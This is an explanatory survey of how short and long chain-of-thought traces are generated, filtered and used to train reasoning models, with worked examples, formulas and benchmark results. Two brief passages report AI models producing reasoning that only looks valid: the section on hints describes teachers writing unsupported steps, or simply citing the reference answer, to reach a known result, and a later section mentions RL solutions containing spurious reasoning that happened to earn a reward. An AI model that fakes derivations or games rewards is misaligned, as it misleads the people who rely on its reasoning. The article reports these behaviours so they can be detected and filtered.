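# Short and Long Chain-of-Thought Training Data for Hard Problems

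## What short and long reasoning traces are

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. Short traces go straight to the answer, while long ones include abandoned attempts, checks and corrections. Developers train models on both kinds, usually by having one model write out solutions for another to imitate. The choice matters because long traces take far more computation to produce, to train on and to generate when the model is used. It also affects most of the field. Raschka (2026) observes in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* that almost all current language models either are reasoning models, which write such a trace before answering, or offer a mode that does so.

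### One problem, two traces

Take a small problem in the style of a school competition: how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 10? A short trace might read:

> The first digit a runs from 1 to 9. The other two digits must add up to 10 − a, which they can do in 11 − a ways. The total is 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54.

A long trace for the same problem, abridged, might read:

> I need a + b + c = 10. The number of ways to split 10 into three parts, zeros allowed, is 12 · 11 / 2 = 66. Wait, that lets the first digit be 0, and 046 is not a three-digit number. So I'll give the first digit 1 in advance and split the remaining 9, which gives 11 · 10 / 2 = 55. Let me check by counting. If a = 1, then b + c = 9, which has 10 solutions. If a = 2, there are 9. The count keeps falling by one until a = 9, which has 2. The sum is 54, not 55, so one of the counts is off. The 55 includes the case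 where the first digit gets all of the remaining 9, which makes a = 10, and that is not a digit. Removing that case leaves 54.

The long trace contains a false start (66), a check (the count by first digit) and a correction (55 to 54). The extra text has no benefit on a problem this easy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes a sample from the training data of its open reasoning model. The problem is about the sum of √((2k − 1)² + a_k²) for k from 1 to n, where the a_k are positive and add up to 17. The smallest possible value of the sum is a whole number for exactly one n, and the task is to find that n. The trace starts with a geometric picture in which each root is the longest side of a right triangle. It then switches to Lagrange multipliers, a calculus method for minimising under a constraint, and arrives at √(n⁴ + 289). It flags this result as "too simplified", goes back over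 the steps, and only then solves for n = 12. The geometric method would have been faster and needed no calculus, because the longest sides laid end to end form a path, and the shortest such path is a straight line of length √(n⁴ + 17²). A clean solution follows the trace, so the sample contains both a long trace and something close to a short one.

### Two meanings of "long"

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. People call a trace "long" either because it has many tokens or because it includes exploration and checking, and papers often mix the two meanings.

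*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) requires a long trace to have more tokens than usual and to include branching, backtracking and error correction. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) defines short and long traces by the structure of their logical steps, with no token count. In a short trace, the number of steps stays under a small bound, each step leads only to the next, and no step recurs. In a long trace, the bound is much larger, one step may open several branches, and a later step may return to an earlier one. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes short traces, which are direct solutions whose every step should be correct, from long ones, which proceed by trial and error. By that standard, the count of 66 above would already make a trace long.

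A longer trace doesn't always contain more exploration. Yeo and colleagues saw that, late in their training runs, a model lengthened its traces on hard questions by repeating itself, while it used the word "alternatively", their rough marker for trying another route, less often. Long traces also vary in how much they branch. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected solutions to the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems from two open models. Solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528 often branch into new ideas, while those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mostly follow one line of deduction. That difference is one reason to suspect that structure may matter more than length.

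But measures of exploration are crude. DeepSeek-AI counted "reflective" words such as "wait" and "verify", but its list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any English prose. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) relies on keywords too, though it also analyses backtracking with length held constant.

Token counts are easier to measure, but studies use different cut-offs. Short traces run roughly from a few hundred to 2,000 tokens, and long ones from several thousand to over 100,000. The mathematics samples in DeepSeek-R1's training data average 6,094 tokens and the logic samples 2,739. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, the trained model used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, and more than 18,000 on the hardest problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a separate thinking phase, averaged 711 tokens per problem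 on the same set.

By contrast, Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, allow 8,192 tokens for a full trace, less than DeepSeek-R1's average on those contests. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) sets its limit at 25,000 tokens to avoid cutting traces off, Li and colleagues stay under 32,000, and *Nemotron-Math* (2025), which describes a set of 7.5 million traces, goes up to 128,000. A finding about "long" traces under the lowest of these limits may not hold under the highest, so a comparison of short and long traces means little unless it gives their lengths.

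### How a model learns from traces

The model that writes the traces is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is distillation. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. For a question x and a teacher's output y₁, …, y_T, trace and answer together, training minimises the loss

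$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where π_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to the next token. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The question itself adds nothing, since trainers normally mask it out.

The loss measures only the student's agreement with the teacher. On the digit problem, it trains the student to write 66 and 55 just as much as 54. It has no term for whether a detour helped, and much of the disagreement about long traces stems from this omission.

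Teacher models also get problems wrong, so most pipelines add rejection sampling, which draws several solutions to each problem and keeps only those that pass a check. Yeo and colleagues drew between 32 and 256 solutions per problem and kept those whose final answer matched the known answer. Matching the final answer does not verify the reasoning that led to it.

Traces can also be used before fine-tuning. Pretraining is a model's first, very large pass over general text. Mid-training comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and typically uses the same next-token loss on selected data, often with longer inputs. For example, *OctoThinker* (2025) first trains Meta's Llama models on 200 billion tokens of high-quality, reasoning-heavy pretraining data, then splits them into three branches trained on short traces, long traces or a mixture.

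Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL for short) needs no teacher. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the code against tests, and correct solutions earn a reward. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 solutions per question and compared each with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

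Suppose four of the sixteen solutions are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen earn the same reward, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

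A model's context length is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Its training or its operator sets this limit. The question, trace and answer must all fit within it, and a trace that is too long stops before the answer, which is the simplest reason long traces need a long context length.

### Scores and tests

Two scores, pass@1 and pass rate, recur in this literature. Despite its name, pass@1 normally comes from many attempts. The tester samples k answers to each question and reports the share that are correct, averaged over the questions. DeepSeek-AI used 64 samples per question on its harder tests. A problem's pass rate is the share of correct answers among those sampled for it, and is a common measure of difficulty.

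The other score, maj@k, takes the most common answer among k attempts and marks only that one. Some papers call it cons@k, for consensus. This voting raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7% on a 2024 mathematics exam, so maj@k and pass@1 scores should not be compared directly. Voting cannot help where the most common answer is wrong. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of the reasoning model o1, lists 69.2% for single attempts on a set of biology questions and 68.4% for the consensus of 64. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) found that the gain also levels off quickly as k grows.

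Most of the tests are in mathematics. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with fifteen problems per exam and whole-number answers. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from an older collection of competition mathematics. Outside mathematics, GPQA Diamond contains questions in biology, chemistry and physics that require doctoral-level knowledge, and HLE, Humanity's Last Exam, contains expert questions from many disciplines. A number after a name gives the year, as in AIME24, which matters because older problems may have leaked into a model's training data. DeepSeek-AI filtered its data for matching word sequences but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases, so it also tested on AIME 2025, which came out after the model's training. AIME has only thirty problems a year, across two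 exams, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

The older tests are now largely too easy for the leading models of late 2026, and small open models are close behind. When they can use Python, the 8-billion- and 30-billion-parameter students in *Nemotron-Math* reach 100% maj@16 on AIME24 and AIME25. A test can also hide real differences between models when their scores are near the maximum. When Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on data from each of their two teachers, both versions scored 95.0% on MATH500, but on AIME24 one scored 52.1% and the other 64.5%. Scores on these tests are still useful for comparing training recipes on small open models, but they don't show how capable the leading models are.

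### From prompts to public traces

Step-by-step solutions began as a prompting trick. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in front of a question, and the model answered in the same style. Asked about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more, a model shown examples with only final answers gave 27. After worked examples, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. The benefit disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, an early sign that extra tokens alone do not improve answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used such traces as training data. They had a 6-billion-parameter model attempt each problem, kept the traces that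 ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process. When the model failed a problem, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. The model reached 72.5% on a commonsense test where a fine-tuned model thirty times larger scored 73.0%. They also pointed out that keeping only correct traces approximates RL with a reward of 1 or 0.

The traces in that work were still short. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with RL to write a long internal chain of thought. It scored 74.4% pass@1 on AIME24, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the raw traces hidden, partly for competitive reasons, so outsiders could not train on them. In January 2025 DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-R1 under a permissive licence, so anyone with enough hardware could run it and keep the traces it wrote. Its precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned by RL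 alone, without any worked solutions, and rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME24 as its traces grew longer. Because those traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, DeepSeek-AI added rounds of fine-tuning on cleaner examples to make R1. It then fine-tuned six smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces. The fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME24, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek-AI had trained directly with RL for over 10,000 steps scored 47.0%. Public training sets of long traces, such as OpenR1-Math-220k and s1K-1.1, followed within the year, so university groups could download the traces instead of generating them.

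## Choosing hard problems and keeping correct solutions

Most public datasets of reasoning traces are made in much the same way. Their builders collect problems, estimate each one's difficulty, drop the easy ones, and use rejection sampling to get a teacher model's correct solutions to the rest.

*Nemotron-Math* follows these steps closely. After removing requests for proofs, which have no final answer to compare, its team had about 175,000 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics, and 651,000 from the question-and-answer sites Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow. They had gpt-oss-120b attempt each problem 16 times in its low-effort mode, which writes short traces, and dropped every problem with a pass rate of 0.8 or more. This left 85,000 forum problems and 262,000 from the other two sites, less than half of the collection. The same model wrote the solutions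 for the training set, and the team discarded those that didn't reach the expected answer.

### Measuring difficulty

At equal data size, leaving out easy problems improves results. *ScaleDiff* (Pei, Pan et al., 2025) split 558,000 mathematics problems with teacher solutions into 192,000 difficult and 366,000 simple ones, then fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on different portions. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the model scored 56.6% when trained on the difficult problems, 53.3% on a random sample of 192,000, and 45.1% on 192,000 simple ones. Training on all 366,000 simple problems raised the score only to 48.9%. The full set did best, at 59.2%, so adding the simple problems to the difficult ones helped, but 366,000 more examples gained only 2.6 points.

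The most direct measure of a problem's difficulty is the pass rate of a reference model, as in Nemotron-Math. Measuring it takes a lot of compute because every problem needs many attempts, and the result is noisy. If a filter drops problems with at least 13 correct answers in 16 attempts, it has about a 25% chance of dropping a problem that the model truly solves 70% of the time, and about a 7% chance of keeping one that it solves 90% of the time.

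Even a single extra attempt at a problem can help a lot in predicting whether a solution is correct, though. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) took 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems and predicted whether each was correct from the pass rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The prediction reached an AUROC of 0.873 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) without using the question or the trace.

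A pass rate depends on both the problem and the model. A problem that gpt-oss-120b solves every time may be far too hard for a student with 7 billion parameters, so some pipelines test the student itself. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) drops the problems that the student solves on every attempt. However, the resulting set may suit other students less well.

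An LLM can also rate a problem's difficulty without solving it, which takes less compute. Pei and colleagues object that such ratings depend heavily on the criteria in the prompt. Their own test takes even less compute because it needs only one token per problem. It uses AdaptThink, a model that other researchers trained to skip its thinking phase whenever skipping does not reduce accuracy. If the model's first token is the marker that closes the thinking phase, the problem counts as simple. Otherwise, it counts as difficult.

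Another way to select hard problems that takes little compute is to have a model answer each problem once and keep the problems with the longest answers. But a response can also be long because the arithmetic is tedious or because the model repeats itself. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) compared training on the 4,000 longest and the 4,000 shortest traces from one source. The longest traces produced better student models, but they also contained more redundant or noisy steps than the set chosen by the paper's own method.

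Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QueST*, compared length directly with a measure of disagreement. They generated 50,000 programming problems, which came without answers, and sampled eight solutions to each. They then ran the solution programs on a set of test inputs and counted how often the outputs differed:

$$\delta(q) = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{f_t}{M}$$

Here M is the number of programs, T is the number of test inputs, and f_t is the number of programs that print the most common output on input t. If five of eight programs agree on an input, that input contributes 3/8 to the average. Hu and colleagues picked 3,000 problems in each of five ways, fine-tuned a model on each selection and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest programming problems:

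| Selection of 3,000 problems | LiveCodeBench score | Average response, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement | 39.28 | 14,200 |
| Longest responses | 38.35 | 22,600 |
| Medium disagreement | 36.35 | 14,100 |
| Random | 36.29 | 11,900 |
| Least disagreement | 32.37 | 6,800 |

Selecting problems by disagreement beats selecting them by length by less than one point, which could easily be noise. The token savings are more convincing, as selecting by disagreement needs about 37% fewer training tokens per response. It also works without an answer key. But programs may disagree because a problem is badly worded. Hu and colleagues removed problems on which more than half of the outputs were empty, but that catches only the worst cases.

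### Generating new difficult problems

Contest problems are scarce because experts write them by hand, and filtering out half of a collection leaves even fewer. Pei and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write new ones. They fine-tuned it on the text of their 192,000 difficult problems, without the solutions, so that it learned to produce similar problems. The model writes a new problem when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. The first-token test rated about 88% of its output difficult, but the same test had selected the model's training data, which makes the figure weaker evidence that the new problems are hard.

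Nobody knows the right answers to these problems, and some may have none. Pei and colleagues left that question for later work. They had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, write one solution to each problem and kept it whether or not it was right. They removed solutions that repeated themselves or never reached a final answer, and problems on which the student model already gave the same answer as Qwen3-8B before any training. These two filters cut about 43% of the data and left 1.15 million examples.

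Adding the generated problems to the original set raised the student's average from 59.2% to 65.9%, close to the teacher's 68.9%. Much of that gain may come from having three times as much data, so comparisons at equal size are a better test of the problems themselves. With 192,000 examples, the filtered generated problems gave 58.4%, the same kind of problems without the filters gave 55.3%, and the original difficult problems gave 56.6%. Unfiltered problems from a generator trained on all problems, including easy ones, gave 50.4%. The generated problems seem about as useful as the originals, and the filters may make them slightly better. Repeated runs on AIME varied by around five points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

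### The arithmetic of rejection sampling

Once the problems are in place, the teacher has to solve them. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct trace in k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

| Pass rate p | At least one correct, k = 8 | At least one correct, k = 64 | Expected correct traces, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | nearly 100% | 4 |
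| 0.2 | 83% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 0.08 |

If each attempt independently has probability p of being correct, the teacher needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct trace. The exact number is 59 for p = 0.05 and 299 for p = 0.01.

Giving every problem the same number of attempts and keeping only the correct solutions shifts the training set toward easier problems. Suppose a set has 1,000 problems, half with a pass rate of 0.5 and half with a pass rate of 0.05, and each problem gets eight attempts. The easier half yields about 2,000 correct traces and the harder half about 200, so only about 9% of the traces kept are for the harder problems.

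A token cap makes this worse. Suppose half of the teacher's correct solutions to a problem with p = 0.05 exceed the cap. The usable pass rate falls to 0.025, and the chance of getting at least one usable correct trace in 64 attempts drops from 96% to 80%. The cap removes the longer half of the correct traces, so the set loses some hard problems and the longest solutions to the rest.

Of the 1,000 traces that *Hint Tuning* (2026) collected, only 421 ended in a correct answer. Keeping only those reduced the standard deviation of trace length from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300, because the wrong traces included most of the very long attempts at difficult problems. Some of those attempts were probably long because the model was making no progress, so removing them was not entirely harmful.

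### Checking the answers

Rejection sampling also depends on the answer key. Forum answers are often incomplete or wrong, so Nemotron-Math used the model to correct them. It collected 16 high-effort solutions per problem and kept the forum's answer if at least one solution matched it. If none did, the most common answer among the 16 replaced it. Manual inspection of the replacements suggested that the forum's answer had usually been wrong. But the rule can fail on the hardest problems. If the forum's answer is right and all 16 solutions are wrong, the model's most common wrong answer becomes the answer key, and traces that reach it count as correct.

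When problems have no reference answer, builders rely on agreement among several solutions. *MatVerse* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for materials science and had a teacher solve each newly written problem ten times, keeping the problem only if at least six solutions gave the same answer. This removes badly posed problems, but it also removes most hard ones. A teacher that solves a problem 30% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting six or more of ten attempts right. With a reliable answer key, one correct solution would be enough, and ten attempts would have a 97% chance of producing one.

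Matching final answers is error-prone because the same number can be written as 1/2, 0.5 or "one half", and a program that recognises too few forms discards good traces. A filter on final answers also keeps traces with flawed steps. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited the reasoning of a medical model step by step before and after distillation. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, where every trace would pass such a filter, 22.1% of the judged steps were wrong before distillation and 37.5% after it.

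### More attempts for hard problems

The simplest remedy for the bias towards easy problems is to give unsolved problems more attempts. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a model attempt each problem twice. Problems with no correct solution get another 10 attempts, and those still unsolved get 100 more. A problem with a pass rate of 0.8 uses 2.4 attempts on average and yields about two correct traces, while one with a pass rate of 0.01 uses about 100 and yields about one. This is far more even than if every problem got the same number of attempts. However, a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 still has about a one-in-three chance of remaining unsolved after all 112 attempts. Liu and colleagues also keep only medium-length solutions to avoid incomplete and repetitive ones, which again removes the longest solutions.

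Failed attempts can also be used as training data. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that repair software, where failed attempts make up much of the data on hard tasks. A second model marks the wrong steps in each failed attempt. The student model still receives those steps as context, but the loss excludes them, so the student can learn how an attempt recovers from a mistake without learning to make the mistake. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bug reports, discarding failed attempts raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points, while keeping them with the wrong steps masked raised it by 3.7 points, to 32.2%.

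### Hints from the known answer

Sampling more attempts eventually becomes inefficient. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B attempt each AIME 2025 problem 64 times, and it failed every attempt on about 13% of the problems. The model may still be able to solve these, since with a pass rate of 0.01 it would fail 64 times in a row more often than not. But finding a correct trace could take hundreds of attempts per problem. The alternative is to show the teacher the answer and ask for a derivation, as Zelikman and colleagues did in 2022.

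HEAL gives the teacher more of this help on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each of 919 older AIME problems. If fewer than 15 were correct, they sampled 30 more with the answer in the prompt. If at most one of the first 30 was correct, they also repaired failed attempts. For each repair, they searched the first third of the failed trace for the step where the teacher's uncertainty about its next tokens jumped the most. They cut the trace just before that step and had the teacher continue from there with the answer provided, so most of the early part of the trace is the teacher's unaided work.

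Any such trace may appear to derive the answer without actually doing so. In the crudest case, the teacher writes something like "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36". In subtler cases, the teacher introduces a key equation without justification, and it happens to lead to the right number. A student trained on these traces learns to write confident but unsupported steps, and it won't have the reference answer when it works on a new problem.

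Zhang and colleagues look for these jumps with a ratio, computed at each step s_t for the known answer a:

$$R_t = \frac{\text{PPL}(s_t)}{\text{NLL}(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_t) + 0.01}$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is high when the teacher assigns the step a low probability based on the preceding text. The denominator is the negative log-probability of the answer after the step, which is small when the teacher assigns the answer a probability close to 1. A routine step with a perplexity of 2 that leaves the denominator at 4 scores about 0.5. An unlikely step with a perplexity of 20 that lowers the denominator to 0.1 scores about 182. The filter excludes the last two steps, where stating the answer is legitimate, and discards the 20% of traces with the highest peak scores.

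This filter can also reject genuine insights. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 30 traces from each stage. It found serious faults in 1 ordinary trace, 8 repaired traces before filtering and 3 after filtering. It judged 13 of 30 rejected traces acceptable. The samples are small and the judge is itself a language model, but the direction of the differences is plausible.

A 14-billion-parameter student trained with HEAL averaged 58.9% over five tests, against 49.3% after ordinary rejection sampling with 30 attempts and 50.8% with 128. A comparison that matched HEAL's sampling budget, with 260 attempts for the hardest problems, reached 51.1%. The hints account for only part of the gain, because HEAL also trains in stages from easy to hard. Without the stages, the AIME24 score fell from 54.0% to 43.3%, and without the shortcut filter it fell to 42.1%. Both scores are still above the budget-matched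 comparison's 34.2%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach a far less favourable conclusion in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They kept the generator, problems and correctness filter the same, and changed only whether the generator saw the answer. A strong reasoning model lost a lot of accuracy when trained on its own answer-conditioned traces. Keeping only correct traces did not prevent this loss, because nearly all traces written towards a known answer end in that answer and so pass the filter.

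The two results are compatible. On the same problems, traces written with the answer in view are worse than unaided ones. HEAL uses them mainly where unaided traces are rare or absent, filters them, and mixes them with a majority of ordinary traces (5,777 of 9,429). Its comparisons show that the full method beats more sampling, but not that answer-conditioned traces are as good as unaided ones.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* trains a separate model to write a trace from a question and its answer, and keeps the trace only if the student answers correctly after reading it. This test rules out incoherent traces, but a trace that only states the answer could still pass. Builders still reconstruct traces from known answers despite this risk. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary rejection sampling where they can, and ask the teacher to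 reconstruct the reasoning where they have a reliable answer but no worked solution.

### Testing the pipeline one step at a time

The broadest public test of these choices is *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026), an open project that ran over 1,000 controlled experiments in 2025. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the anonymous submission of the same work, describes the procedure. For each option at each step, the team built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. The highest-scoring option usually became the default for the next step. This is a sensible way to search, but it can miss options that work well only in combination.

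The source of the questions made the largest difference. Among 27 sources of programming questions, the best gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst 21.6. Human-written and model-written questions did about equally well. Adding weaker sources for variety lowered the score, from 41.3 with the two best programming sources to 36.4 with the top 16.

An LLM's difficulty rating worked best for choosing code questions within a source, and response length worked best for mathematics and science questions. Both beat older filters that classify text by its wording. Compared with choosing questions at random, the best filter improved results by about 4% in mathematics and 6% in code.

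Guha and colleagues then compared one, four and 16 answers per question, holding the total number of examples constant. Scores hardly changed. In science, for example, the best setting with 16 answers averaged 36.2, and the plain version with one answer averaged 35.5. Builders can therefore make a dataset up to 16 times larger without finding new questions, with almost no loss per example. The final set of 1.2 million examples comes from about 75,000 questions.

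Checking the answers brought no clear gain. In mathematics, training on a random half of the answers gave an average score of 41.6, while training on a half that GPT had verified gave 40.0. Programming answers that passed model-written tests were no better than unchecked ones. The team dropped the step. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) likewise finds that neither the correctness of the traces nor the variety of the questions is the main bottleneck in distilling long traces.

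The result may not hold for larger students. On an earlier version of the data, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 41.9 with verified answers and 45.0 with unverified ones. The order reversed at 32 billion parameters, with 64.5 for verified answers and 62.1 for unverified ones. One possible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that verification removes some hard problems but leaves a higher share of correct steps, which help a larger model more.

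QwQ-32B was a better programming teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scores well below DeepSeek-R1 on several tests, including by 23 points on a set of Indian engineering-entrance problems. Students that learned programming from QwQ-32B averaged 44.2, compared with 42.3 for those that learned from DeepSeek-R1. Being weaker does not in itself make a model a better teacher, since students of a third model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only 29.0. Pei and colleagues also found that a teacher's strength mattered little. When they replaced a teacher of 235 billion parameters with one of 8 billion, their student's score fell by one point.

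The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, was the strongest of its size with open training data in 2025. It outscored DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model by 69.0% to 51.3% on AIME24, 53.3% to 38.0% on AIME25, 53.7% to 33.2% on GPQA Diamond and 51.7% to 34.5% on recent LiveCodeBench problems. The two training sets differ in teacher, size and questions, so the gaps reflect the combined effect of the whole recipe.

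Recipes like this one generate a lot of text and then discard much of it. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to judge a trace before the teacher has finished it. They have the teacher write only the first 100 tokens, in which it usually restates the problem, and then measure the student's loss on those tokens after shifting the student's weights a set distance from their starting point. The shift makes harder problems stand out in the loss, which otherwise indicates little about difficulty. The researchers drop the easier group, have the teacher extend the rest to 1,000 tokens, and use the losses on these longer openings to pick a varied sample. The teacher writes full traces only for the problems in that sample.

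A student trained on 5,000 examples chosen this way matched one trained on 89,000 filtered mathematics examples from OpenThoughts, and with 7,500 examples it did 2.5% better. Jin and colleagues use the same kind of signal to choose the teacher, picking the one whose opening tokens the untrained student predicts best. If that rule holds up, it would help explain why a weaker teacher can produce a better student, since the result would depend partly on how well the teacher's writing fits the student.

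## Generating short and long traces for the same problem

The same problem can have a 300-token solution and a 30,000-token one, and builders who want both need a way to control length. The easiest is to use a teacher with an effort setting. Otherwise, they can choose a teacher that already writes at the right length, make a model write more than it normally does, or sample many solutions and select by length. Each method changes more about the traces than their length, which makes it harder to compare short and long ones fairly.

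### One teacher at several effort levels

gpt-oss-120b has low, medium and high effort modes. *Nemotron-Math* uses all three, each with and without Python. With Python, the model can pause its trace to run a program and read the output. Each problem goes in once and comes out with eight solutions in each of the six settings, or 48 in total. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compares the final answers with the reference answer. Of about 16.7 million attempts, 7.5 million matched and stayed in the dataset.

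On the 85,000 forum problems, each setting had 680,000 attempts, so the published counts give the yields:

| Effort | Kept without Python | Yield | Kept with Python | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 191,000 | 28% | 271,000 | 40% |
| Medium | 354,000 | 52% | 401,000 | 59% |
| High | 438,000 | 64% | 466,000 | 69% |

Python adds 12 points at low effort but only 4 at high effort, perhaps because in a long trace the model can do much of the work a program would do.

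The gap between low and high effort is partly caused by the problem filter, which had already removed the problems that low effort solves at least 80% of the time. Suppose low effort solves half of a collection 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, while high effort solves them 95% and 60% of the time. The yields over the whole collection are 55% and 78%, a gap of 23 points. After the filter removes the easier half, the yields are 20% and 60%, a gap of 40 points.

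The reference answers also favour high-effort solutions. Where the forum's answer was missing or replaced, the reference came from the high-effort solutions. At least one of them therefore counts as correct automatically, and a low-effort solution that disagrees with the reference is discarded even if it is right.

The average forum problem has 2.2 low-effort traces without Python and 5.2 high-effort ones. If low effort solves a problem 10% of the time, eight attempts have a 43% chance of producing no short trace. With a high-effort pass rate of 60%, the chance of producing no long trace is below 0.1%. Short traces made this way therefore cover easier problems than the long ones, unless the builder keeps only the problems that have both.

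High effort also doesn't guarantee a long trace. Of the 5.4 million traces for the problems from Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, only about 356,000 have more than 16,000 tokens. Even if all of those came from high effort, at least 84% of the high-effort traces would have 16,000 tokens or fewer.

*K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open 70-billion-parameter model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a fine-tuning set built with the same three modes. The model's developers used gpt-oss-120b to regenerate most of the answers at low, medium and high effort. They started each trace with a marker for its effort level, so a single student learns all three lengths and the user can choose between them.

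### Sampling long traces from a reasoning model

Long traces usually come from a reasoning model that exposes its thinking, and the choice of this teacher model largely determines their length. The training sets s1K and s1K-1.1 pair 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 respectively, and *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that the DeepSeek-R1 traces are much longer.

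But traces from a new teacher also differ in reasoning style. *Nemotron-Math* took 50,000 forum problems that already had traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528, and trained the same 30-billion-parameter student on either those traces or high-effort traces from gpt-oss-120b. Both sets had 264,000 examples. On AIME25, the student scored 59.4% with the DeepSeek traces and 77.1% with the gpt-oss ones. A half-and-half mixture gave 66.3%, so the two styles did not complement each other. The gap between the two teachers is nearly 18 points even though both sets consist of long traces. If an experiment takes its short traces from one model and its long traces from another, its results therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to length.

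In fields where no good reasoning teacher exists, developers can train one with RL. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report from Tencent on a model that helps robots interpret what their cameras see, describes how. The developers first fine-tuned a model on a large set of questions with direct answers and a few tens of thousands of verified long traces, which were there mainly to teach the format. RL then improved the reasoning. The resulting model attempted questions from the direct-answer set four times each, and the developers applied three filters:

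- The final answer had to score above a threshold on the reward used in RL, which gives partial credit to near misses such as a slightly misplaced point.
- A language model judged whether the steps were coherent, free of repetition and consistent with the image.
- Questions on which the attempts agreed had priority.

About a million long traces remained, for questions that previously had only a bare answer. The agreement filter adds to the usual bias towards easy problems.

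The developers then went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the new traces and the remaining direct answers. They did not keep training the RL model because they judged that it had become too narrow. They also avoided training on solutions from the RL run, which mix sound reasoning with spurious reasoning that happened to earn a reward.

### Building long traces from models that write short ones

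OpenAI hides o1's raw traces, but the ChatGPT website showed outlines of them, with a sentence or two under each short heading. Chae, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *One Missing Piece for Open-Source Reasoning Models*, used these outlines to get long traces from GPT-4o, which rarely writes more than 1,000 tokens when simply asked to reason step by step. They collected the outlines for 1,000 problems by hand. They also calculated how many hidden tokens o1 had used on each problem by subtracting the length of the visible response from the total that OpenAI's API reported.

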